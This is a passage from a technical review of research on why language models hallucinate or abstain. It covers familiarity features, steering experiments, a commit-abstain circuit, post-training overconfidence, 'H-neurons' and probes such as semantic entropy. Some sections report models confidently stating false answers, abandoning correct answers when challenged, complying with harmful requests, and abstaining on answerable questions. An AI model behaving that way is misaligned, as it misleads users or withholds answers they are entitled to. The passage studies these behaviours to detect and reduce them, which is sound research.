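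They then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range, only at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Raising the feature to the extreme value that steering produces increased abstention by 12 points. The original method, which also changed the tokens after the name, increased it by 46 points on a different set of questions. Changing those later tokens probably accounts for much of the original method's effect.

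Next, they paired 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. The model abstained 28 points more often on the unknown entities. To see how much of this gap each feature could explain, Che and Li copied its value from one question in a pair to the other:

| Feature | Gap reproduced by copying the unknown entity's value into the known entity's question | Gap removed by copying in the other direction |
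|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |

None of these effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. There were too few pairs to rule out modest effects, but neither feature seems to account for most of the difference in abstention.

Familiarity itself could still matter, because a model can represent it in more than one way. Che and Li tested this with 500 pairs of names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Answers were 11 points more accurate when the prompt used the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered nearly all of that gain, so the useful information was present at that token. Copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of the gain.

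Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between average activations on known and unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, cancelling the difference along this direction removed 61% of the abstention gap, while adding it to questions about known entities reproduced only 27%. In Llama 3.1 8B, cancelling it removed 7% of the gap and adding it reproduced 89%. Other components in Llama may compensate when the difference is cancelled, so the removal test could understate the direction's role.

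These results need not contradict the large drop in abstention that Ferrando and colleagues got by editing the weights. Their edit removed the direction at every token and in every layer, while the later tests changed one token in one layer. Che and Li found that removing a different direction, which controls refusals of harmful requests, lowered refusals by 5 points when done at a single place and by 45 when done everywhere. The unknown-entity direction may also have most of its effect at tokens other than the name.

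Experiments with other familiarity features have also found that detecting unknown names is easier than controlling abstention. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a different feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model abstained. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a familiarity feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not affect abstention either. Disabling 200 such features at once raised the share of wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced the share of right ones from 8% to zero.

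### Models that answer by default

In Anthropic's account of Haiku, the model declines to answer by default, and familiarity with an entity turns this default off. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this description well, because without steering it abstained on only a third of Che and Li's questions about entities it knew almost nothing about. A familiarity feature can influence abstention in such a model, but most of its hallucinations about unknown names may occur without a feature misfiring.

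*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) reports a clearer case of answering by default. The study tested three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters on 784 questions, 153 of which concerned obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B never abstained on the obscure questions and answered a third of them correctly. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended. Nearly all of those questions name a year, so the model seems to have reacted more to the date than to its lack of knowledge.

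Kazei then looked for a direction in Qwen that separates upcoming abstentions from upcoming wrong answers, and added it just before the first word of the answer. On 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, adding the direction at the highest strength made every response open with typical abstention wording, such as "As of". But only 30% of the responses were abstentions, and the others went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to start with those words worked about as well. Adding the opposite direction turned 77% of 30 abstentions into wrong answers. The direction appears to control how the response opens, while the rest depends on what the model has already written and whether it has learned the fact.

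A search of 32,768 sparse autoencoder features found one that produces the abstention wording, but no comparable feature for hallucination. Kazei concludes that Qwen hallucinates when its ordinary answering process runs without the needed fact. This is reasonable, although the autoencoder captured only about half the variation in the activations and might have missed a hallucination feature. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder's *Where Confabulation Lives*, however, found directions associated with made-up facts about unknown entities, and steering with them could change models' behaviour.

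Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku, abstaining on 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from post-training. Llama's developers describe a stage that teaches the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, whereas the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If so, developers may have to train a circuit like Haiku's into a model, and we should not expect to find one in every model that can recognise names.

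*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) also supports this distinction between recognising a name and acting on it. It reports that a family of models trained for Polish wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, even though a simple measure of the models' activations identified the names as unfamiliar almost perfectly.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the work to twelve models and tested whether the signal depends on the language of the question. Probes trained on Polish questions kept at least 96% of their AUROC on English questions about the same people and places. On names the probes had not seen in training, those for the Polish-trained Bielik models kept at least 98%, while those for two Gemma 4 models kept 74–93%. The names were the same in both languages, so the test shows only that the signal persists when the surrounding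 words change.

### Names that a model only half knows

The explanation of the Karpathy error depends on a model recognising a name without being able to produce the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues did not test such names separately. They discarded entities for which the model got exactly one attribute right. They counted a film as known if the model got at least two of its six attributes right, so the known group probably included some half-known names, but the results do not distinguish them.

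If false familiarity causes hallucinations, then among names for which the model lacks the requested fact, more familiar names should lead it to make up an answer more often instead of abstaining. Comparing famous names with invented ones can't test this, because the model has usually learned more about the famous ones.

Familiarity seems to vary by degree. Galeone and colleagues found an attention head in Gemma 2 2B whose output separates common from obscure real entities almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). Brzezinka tested models on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places, divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and on 240 invented names. In the models trained for Polish, the familiarity signal rose with popularity (average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, the signal separated real names from invented ones but hardly varied with popularity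 (0.11 at most).

Of the four models whose answers Brzezinka examined in most detail, only Gemma 4 12B ever abstained, so it provides the best evidence on half-known names. The questions covered 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Among the well-known athletes, the model abstained mainly on those who were less familiar according to its activations, as it would if a familiarity-based switch controlled abstention. Among the obscure and invented athletes, however, this familiarity signal did not reliably predict abstention. The model abstained on 81% of the obscure athletes and 64% of the invented ones, although one would expect real names to seem more familiar. The samples are too small to draw firm conclusions from that difference, but the results offer little support for the idea that slight familiarity leads to made-up answers.

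Steering still had a strong effect. Adding a familiarity direction reduced abstention on both obscure and invented athletes to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Subtracting it made the model abstain on every well-known athlete. Brzezinka notes that this does not show the model's natural familiarity signal controls whether it abstains, because the intervention acted on every token of the answer as well as on the question. Familiarity is clearly not the only influence, since in the larger dataset Gemma 4 12B abstained in 52–64% of answers about real people but only 3% of those about real cities, perhaps because it had learned to be careful about biographies.

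Error rates by popularity give indirect evidence of false familiarity. Cheang and colleagues sorted Llama 3 8B's answers by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were errors that barely depended on the subject. For the most popular, 34% of answers were errors of this kind, 14% were errors that drew heavily on the subject, and 52% were right. The 34% are good candidates for false familiarity, because the model may recognise the name but retrieve little about it. But the test used sentence completion, which encourages the model to give an answer whether or not it recognises the name.

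Two newer tests found no simple link between fame and error. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of stated facts that were correct for entities of low, medium and high popularity. GPT-5.4 scored 76%, 75% and 79%, so it was not noticeably less accurate on entities of medium popularity, where half-known names might be most common. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), each question about scientists had a right and a wrong candidate. In every model setting, errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple bias towards famous names would produce. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when it was not. This counts more against a general bias towards fame than against the circuit in Haiku, because choosing between two names is a different task from deciding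 whether to answer at all.

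## Early commitment, late correction and overconfidence in the last layers

Familiarity features may influence whether a model answers, but they don't show how deep in the network a false answer forms. Depth matters for choosing a remedy because a fact missing from the early layers is a different problem from confidence added in the last few. Nguyen and colleagues give the most detailed account. They conclude that open models first build up a push to answer, then correct it in late layers, often by too little. Their measurements of when models answer are informative, but their experiments on individual components support this explanation less well.

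### Missing facts and failed selection

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted errors by which of the two recall steps described by Geva and colleagues had failed. The early MLP layers might not add the right fact, or the later attention heads might not extract it. Yu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B, with about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is".

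One study sorted wrong answers using the logit lens, a technique that converts a vector from an earlier layer into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. For each wrong answer, the researchers applied it to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer did not rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they classed the error as missing knowledge. Otherwise they classed it as failed selection, which made up 78% of errors in Llama 2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J. Missing-knowledge errors tended to involve obscure subjects and nonsensical answers. In failed-selection errors, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

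The 1% threshold is lenient. For Llama 2 it covers 320 tokens, and a common answer such as "Paris" might rank that high for many subjects even if the model hasn't learned the fact, so the shares for failed selection are probably too high. However, a causal test gave some support to the distinction between missing knowledge and failed selection. The researchers added noise to the subject until the model shifted towards the right answer, then swapped individual vectors between the noisy and original runs. The early MLP layers mattered most for missing-knowledge errors, and the later attention layers mattered most for failed selection.

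If this account is right, a false answer can begin in either the early or the late layers. The account does not explain where confidence comes from, and it includes no step that detects a missing fact.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a case in which late layers make answers worse. They gave models prompts with several worked examples, either correct or incorrect, and read off a prediction at each layer. The two kinds of prompt had similar effects in the early layers, but after a "critical layer", accuracy with the incorrect examples fell steadily. Some attention heads in the late layers copied false information from the examples, and disabling those heads reduced the drop in accuracy. On this account, stopping at an earlier layer would have given a better answer. But the false information came from the prompt, so the result may not apply when a model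 answers from memory.

### Confidence in the last layers

A network can change its confidence in an answer without changing the answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes individual neurons that do this. One of them, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, acts through the normalisation step that rescales the vector before the output. Suppose two candidate words have scores of 4 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving both scores changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, but the first word is still more likely. Other neurons move the output closer to the overall frequency of words in text, which the output tends to resemble when the model is uncertain. If such neurons failed to lower confidence in a false answer, the overconfidence would arise at the end of the network, even if the answer was formed much earlier.

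In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that overconfidence also depends on training. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after post-training, and counted the wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 95%. Each model gave between 38 and 104 such answers before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards.

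Confident right answers also became more common, so the increase in confident errors partly reflects higher confidence in general. But the counts imply that 3–4% of the answers above the threshold were wrong before post-training and 11–26% afterwards. In a well-calibrated model, the figure would be at most 5%. The chat format explains some of the change. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the original models, confident errors became less common but were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training.

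The researchers then used the logit lens to see in which layers this confidence appears. For answers given with at least 95% confidence, the model's eventual choice took a lasting lead only in about the last 15% of layers. The margin in favour of a wrong answer stayed near zero until then and rose to more than 4 points. They conclude that early commitment does not occur in factual errors. However, confident right answers followed almost the same path, so the late rise seems to be how these models reach any confident answer, and it would not help a detector tell right answers from wrong ones.

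The logit lens may also miss an early decision, because it shows only information that the output step can already turn into a word. In Agarwal's experiments, information was present for many layers before it affected the next word. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) cautions that the top word in the middle layers is often not a possible answer.

*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports the factor by which a network's scores must be rescaled at each depth to make its confidence accurate, where 1 means no change. In networks trained at a fixed depth, the factor stayed between 1.38 and 1.63 at every earlier depth and fell to about 1 only at the end. In networks trained to produce output at varying depths, it stayed near 1 throughout. A sudden change in confidence near the last layer may therefore partly reflect the depth at which the output step was trained.

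The confidence a model states in words also seems to form fairly late. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence statements to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Within each model, at least 80% of these components were the same across datasets. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that calibration training mainly changes a late step that turns an existing signal into stated confidence. Neither result shows that the decision to answer is equally late.

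### Measuring the decision to answer

Nguyen and colleagues studied that decision directly in ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: KUQ (unsettled questions), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a reading passage) and MuSiQue (multi-step questions). Half the test questions were answerable.

They compiled a list of 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. They then defined the commit-abstain margin for a question *x* as

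Δ(*x*) = *z*(*c*\*) − *z*(*a*\*)

where *z* is a token's score before the conversion to probabilities, *c*\* is the highest-scoring answering token and *a*\* is the highest-scoring abstaining token. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were responses that began like an answer and then changed course.

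The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, so information about answerability reaches the output. The models still answered 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The models made the opposite error just as often, abstaining on 29% of answerable questions on average. Qwen 3.5 9B, which answered the fewest unanswerable questions, abstained on 45% of the answerable ones. An explanation of why models answer when they should abstain covers only about half of these two kinds of error.

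The scoring also differs from a test of hallucination. It counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a correct decision to answer, and it counts abstaining on an answerable KUQ question as an error even if the model does not know the answer.

Some of the "unanswerable" labels are debatable too. In one of two published case studies, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve how people with multiple sclerosis are monitored. It replied that data sharing and patient engagement could. This counts as a false commitment because the question is an open research problem, but the reply is reasonable. In the other, Ministral 3B was given a passage stating that many of the Labour Party's key figures lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament, and was asked whose key figures returned. It replied that Labour's did not return, which corrects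 the false premise. If many cases are like these, the 27% overstates how often the models hallucinated.

### Dividing the margin among components

Because component outputs add up in the residual stream, the margin is also a sum:

Δ(*x*) = *κ*(*x*) + *v*₁(*x*) + *v*₂(*x*) + … + *v*ₖ(*x*)

Each *v* is one component's contribution, measured by projecting its output at the end of the prompt onto the direction that separates the answering token from the abstaining one. Positive contributions favour answering, and *κ* is the sum of the few terms that belong to no component. The calculation holds the final normalisation fixed because otherwise the contributions could not be added together.

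For the question about multiple sclerosis, the margin was +7.94. An MLP layer about 70% of the way through the network contributed +8.27, and the last MLP layer contributed −2.73, which fits the idea of a strong push followed by a weak correction. The other case fits less well. The components that the researchers identified as important summed to −5.22, but the full margin was +1.37, so the push to answer must have come from the rest of the network.

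To select the important components, the researchers multiplied the output of each candidate by a gate, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the gates, to minimise

*L* = −average of (2*y* − 1) Δ(*x*)

where *y* is 1 for answerable questions and 0 for unanswerable ones. Minimising *L* raises the margin on answerable questions and lowers it on unanswerable ones. The procedure had three steps:

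1. Train the gates on this objective alone.
2. Continue from there with added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stays mostly closed, label its component "abstention-promoting".
3. Return to the result of step 1 and add pressure to close every gate. If a gate stays mostly open, label its component "commitment-promoting".

A component matters little if its gate just follows the pressure. The researchers ran the procedure ten times per model on 72 to 87 pre-selected candidates and kept those that received the same label at least eight times. These components formed the "commit-abstain circuit", which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP layers. The sum of the circuit components' contributions had the same sign as the full margin on 88% of test questions.

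The labels are easy to misread. Roughly speaking, a gate stays open if the component's contribution is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whether or not it favours answering. Nguyen and colleagues give the first example below, and the second follows from the same rule:

| Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | What the component does | Label |
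|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Always favours answering | Abstention-promoting |
| 0 | −2 | Favours abstaining when it should | Commitment-promoting |

A component that behaves exactly as a useful abstention signal should could therefore end up in the "commitment-promoting" group.

One part of the evidence on depth comes from the contributions themselves. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer or correctly abstain. After that, the running total fell sharply when the model abstained. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little for the model to abstain. This is reasonable evidence of a late correction, close to where Huang and colleagues saw confidence rise.

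The other part relies on the labels. In every model, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in the first 80% of the layers. But the difference in average depth was sometimes tiny. In Gemma 3 4B, the average abstention-promoting component was less than one layer deeper than the average commitment-promoting one.

### Removing and amplifying the components

If the labels were accurate, removing commitment-promoting components should make a model abstain more. It mostly did the opposite:

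| Components removed | Decisions that changed from abstaining to answering | Decisions that changed from answering to abstaining | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Nguyen and colleagues call the commitment result counterintuitive. They suggest that these components maintain the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions, which collapses without them. In support of this, removing the same number of random components lowered AUROC by only 0.07. Put more simply, the group probably includes components that favour abstaining on unanswerable questions, which the labelling rule allows.

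The result for abstention-promoting components depends heavily on two models. Removing these components changed 53% of decisions from abstaining to answering in Llama 3.2 3B and 45% in Phi-4-mini. Across the other eight models, removal changed an average of 9.2% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 9.5% from answering to abstaining. In four of those eight, it produced more new abstentions than new answers.

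Amplification matched the labels better. The researchers multiplied the outputs of each group by up to three:

| | False commitment | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.296 | 0.320 |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 0.197 | 0.415 |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 0.418 | 0.210 |

Amplifying the abstention-promoting components reduced false commitments by a third but added almost as many false abstentions. Because half the questions were answerable, the overall share of wrong decisions barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%. Requiring a larger margin before the model answers would similarly replace false commitments with false abstentions, without any knowledge of the circuit. The reduction varied widely between models, with the false commitment rate falling from 35% to 14% in Phi-4-mini but only from 43% to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

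The researchers also amplified the chosen components enough to dominate the rest of the residual stream. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 10 cut false abstention to about 6%, but multiplying the abstention-promoting ones by 1,000 still left false commitment at about 26%. They conclude that the abstention signals are too weak to guarantee an abstention by themselves.

The method of classifying responses may explain this difference. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so if extreme amplification makes the output meaningless, it will almost always count as an answer. The results fit this explanation. The test of abstention-promoting components used only questions that a model had originally answered when it should have abstained. In seven of the ten models, amplifying the components by three turned some of these answers into abstentions, but when they were amplified by 1,000,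 nearly all of those abstentions counted as answers again.

The components are still informative, since a classifier trained on their contributions was better than the margin at deciding when to abstain. But the interventions showed a shift in how willing the models are to answer, and this doesn't establish that a late correction normally fails.

### Does this contradict a default of declining?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining is compatible with the early push to answer in the open models, because the two findings describe different things. A default is what a model does when nothing overrides it, while the commit-abstain study measures the depth at which components affect the next word. "Can't answer" features could be active by default from an early layer but lower the scores of answering words only near the last layer. A running total of direct contributions to the output would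 then show only the late effect.

The questions differ too. Haiku's circuit concerns unfamiliar names, while many of the unanswerable questions in the other study mention familiar things. No one can say when an unsolved problem will be solved, even a well-known one. Recognising the topic might wrongly switch off a default like Haiku's, so the model would need another signal to make it abstain. The late correction could be that signal, and a single model might have both mechanisms. Tracing both kinds of question in the same model could test this.

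The accounts would conflict if either were meant to describe language models in general. The ten open models had no common default. Ministral 14B abstained on only 9% of answerable questions and answered 36% of unanswerable ones, while Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 46% and answered 21%. Much of this variation could be explained by differences in post-training, which Kazei suggested as the reason for a similar contrast.

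Steering experiments suggest that abstention depends on more than the last layers. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differed in one respect, such as whether a novel was real or invented. They averaged the difference in activations over 64 pairs and used the resulting direction to steer Qwen3-4B. Steering changed abstention most in the middle layers, and random directions had no effect. However, a change made in the middle layers also passes through every later layer, so the result does not show where the model normally decides whether to abstain.

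Itai and colleagues found similar directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. The directions partly overlapped, and steering with one also affected the other two kinds of abstention. Abstention and refusals of harmful requests therefore seem to share some mechanisms.

### Hallucination as over-compliance

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that such behaviours, including hallucination, result from over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. Their evidence comes from individual neurons in the MLP layers of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

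To find these neurons, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of a large set of trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. For the tokens that contained the actual answer, they measured each neuron's share of its layer's output:

contribution of neuron *j* = ‖*h*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖

where *h*ⱼ is what the neuron adds and *h* is the layer's whole output. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from these values, with a penalty that set most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons". The classifiers used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

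On new trivia questions, the classifiers identified wrong answers with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also worked on questions about invented things in most of the models, with accuracy as high as 97%. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, accuracy on these questions was 43%, below the 51% from random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The trend was not perfectly steady, but it appeared in very different tasks, which is good evidence that the neurons affect more than factual recall.

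The four tests are weaker evidence that these neurons cause hallucination, because none of them measured wrong answers to ordinary questions, the errors the researchers had used to find the neurons. The test of accepting a false premise comes closest, since doing so often leads to a made-up answer. In the test of misleading information, following a supplied text counts as a fault. Bang and colleagues count the opposite, ignoring a supplied text, as hallucination, so suppressing these neurons could make that kind more common. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

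Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They too could detect wrong answers from a handful of neurons, with AUROCs from 0.61 on general web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones. But the particular neurons were not special, since 19 of the 22 selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons that were not selected, and the selection changed considerably when the researchers resampled the training data.

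Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in Gemma and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in MedGemma. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy, which would be unexpected if the neurons simply controlled how much a model hallucinates. The drops could partly reflect more abstentions, so these figures do not show whether hallucination rose or fell.

Researchers also disagree about when the tendency arises. Gao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the post-trained models also detected errors in the base models. In most of the models, post-training changed the H-neurons less than other neurons. They conclude that the cause lies in pre-training, whereas Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors to post-training. Both could be right, because a model may learn to guess in pre-training and become much more confident in its guesses during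 post-training.

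## Probes that detect hallucinated answers and entities

Gao and colleagues found neurons that could flag many wrong answers, but suppressing those neurons was not enough to control hallucination. A detector needs only some difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, so researchers have built probes for hallucination without settling the disputes about its mechanisms.

### How to build a probe

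To build a probe, researchers collect answers from the model and label each one right or wrong, using an answer key, a web search or another language model. They then choose a layer and a token position, and record the model's activation vector there for every answer. Layers between the middle and the end of the network usually work best. If the position is the last token of the question, the probe can predict whether the answer will be right before the model writes it. Choosing a token in the answer lets the probe use what the model wrote.

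The standard classifier is a logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the activation vector, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. If the sum inside the brackets is 2, *p* is 0.88, and if it is −1, *p* is 0.27. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average cross-entropy,

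CE(*y*, *p*) = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

where *y* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A vector in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters has about 4,000 dimensions, enough for the classifier to fit accidents of the training set, so builders usually add a penalty for large weights.

The last choice is a threshold for *p*, above which the system treats an answer as suspect. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so two probes with the same AUROC can perform differently at the chosen threshold.

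Probes add little computation because the model computes *h* anyway. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues timed five probes on Llama 2 7B in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026). The slowest took about 7 milliseconds per answer, while generating the answer took over 4 seconds.

### Finding the right token

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. Most of the false ones paired a subject with a value from another row of the same table, such as hydrogen with the atomic number 34. They fed the statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, trained a small neural network on the activations from one layer, and tested it on a topic left out of training.

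Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. In OPT, the best of the five layers tested was the 20th of 32, where accuracy ranged from 61% on statements about animals to 81% on statements about cities. The same classifier reached only 54% when it used vectors from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the statements was little help in telling true ones from false ones. Asking OPT whether a statement was true, with a few examples in the prompt, also gave 54%.

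Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model might write something its own activations mark as false because it produces one token at a time and cannot take any back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", for example, few true endings remain. But most of their test statements came from tables rather than from the model, and detecting a model's own errors is a different problem.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that the models wrote themselves, at whatever length they liked. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without chat training, on ten datasets. Earlier probes had usually read the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues also tried the "exact answer" tokens, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, which they located with the help of a language model. On trivia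 questions, the chat models gave these AUROCs:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the end of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| No probe: lowest output score among the exact answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Choosing the exact answer helped a lot in Mistral but only slightly in Llama, where the model's ordinary output scores worked nearly as well as the probe.

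Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the errors by how the answers varied. A probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Telling one type of response from all the others is not quite the same as detecting errors, but these scores suggest that the signal is weakest for repeatable mistakes, which a user can't catch by asking again.

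### Semantic entropy

The main alternative to probes uses only a model's outputs. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a model without a fact often gives different answers on different attempts. For instance, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The answers have to be compared by meaning rather than word by word, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

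Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a specialised classifier.
3. Compute the entropy over clusters, *H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*.

In a simple version, *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in cluster *c*. If all ten answers agree, *H* is 0. If nine agree and one differs, *H* is 0.33, and if they split into clusters of four, three and three, it is 1.09. A high value is a sign that the answer may be arbitrary.

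Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. A logistic regression on the model's final hidden state scored 0.687 and did worse still on datasets it had not been trained on. Semantic entropy needs no labelled training set that new data could differ from. However, the comparison probably underestimates probes, because the final hidden state is often not the best one to probe.

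Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. If a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error. Clustering can also cause the method to flag correct answers. In one of their examples, it did so because it separated answers that gave the exact launch date of a television service from those that gave only the year. Sampling ten answers also takes far more computation than reading one vector.

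### Made-up entities in long answers

Most tests of probes use short questions with one answer, but a long reply may mix dozens of true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores each token as the model writes. Three of them, Obeso, Ferrando and Nanda, had also worked on the familiarity features in Gemma, but the probe does not use those features or any circuit, so its success is no evidence for the mechanistic accounts.

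The team needed long answers with many checkable details. They took 2,280 prompts from an existing set, LongFact, and wrote about ten times as many for a new set, LongFact++. Most of the new prompts are questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest ask for biographies, research summaries with references, or the background of famous court cases. Each prompt also asks for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so the model has many chances to make something up.

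Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out entities such as people, dates and citations in each answer and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. To be supported, an entity had to be both real and correct in its context. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In another test, on rewritten Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors, the system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Labelling errors like these limit how well a probe can learn and how precisely its performance can be measured.

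The linear probe is the logistic regression described above, applied to every token at a layer 95% of the way through the network. Training it on every token of a hallucinated entity would be misleading, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

*L* = (1 − *ω*) Σᵢ *u*ᵢ CE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + *ω* Σₛ CE(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ within *s*)

The first sum runs over tokens and gives those inside an entity ten times the weight (*u*) of other tokens. The second runs over entities (*s*) and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. During training, *ω* rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all the tokens and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

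A second version adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices inserted into the network's layers. They let the network itself adjust to the detection task. Here are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
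| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did respectably on medical prompts from HealthBench and on mathematics, given that they had seen neither in training. The linear probe's advantage was less consistent in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, scored higher than the probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy was marginally ahead on mathematics.

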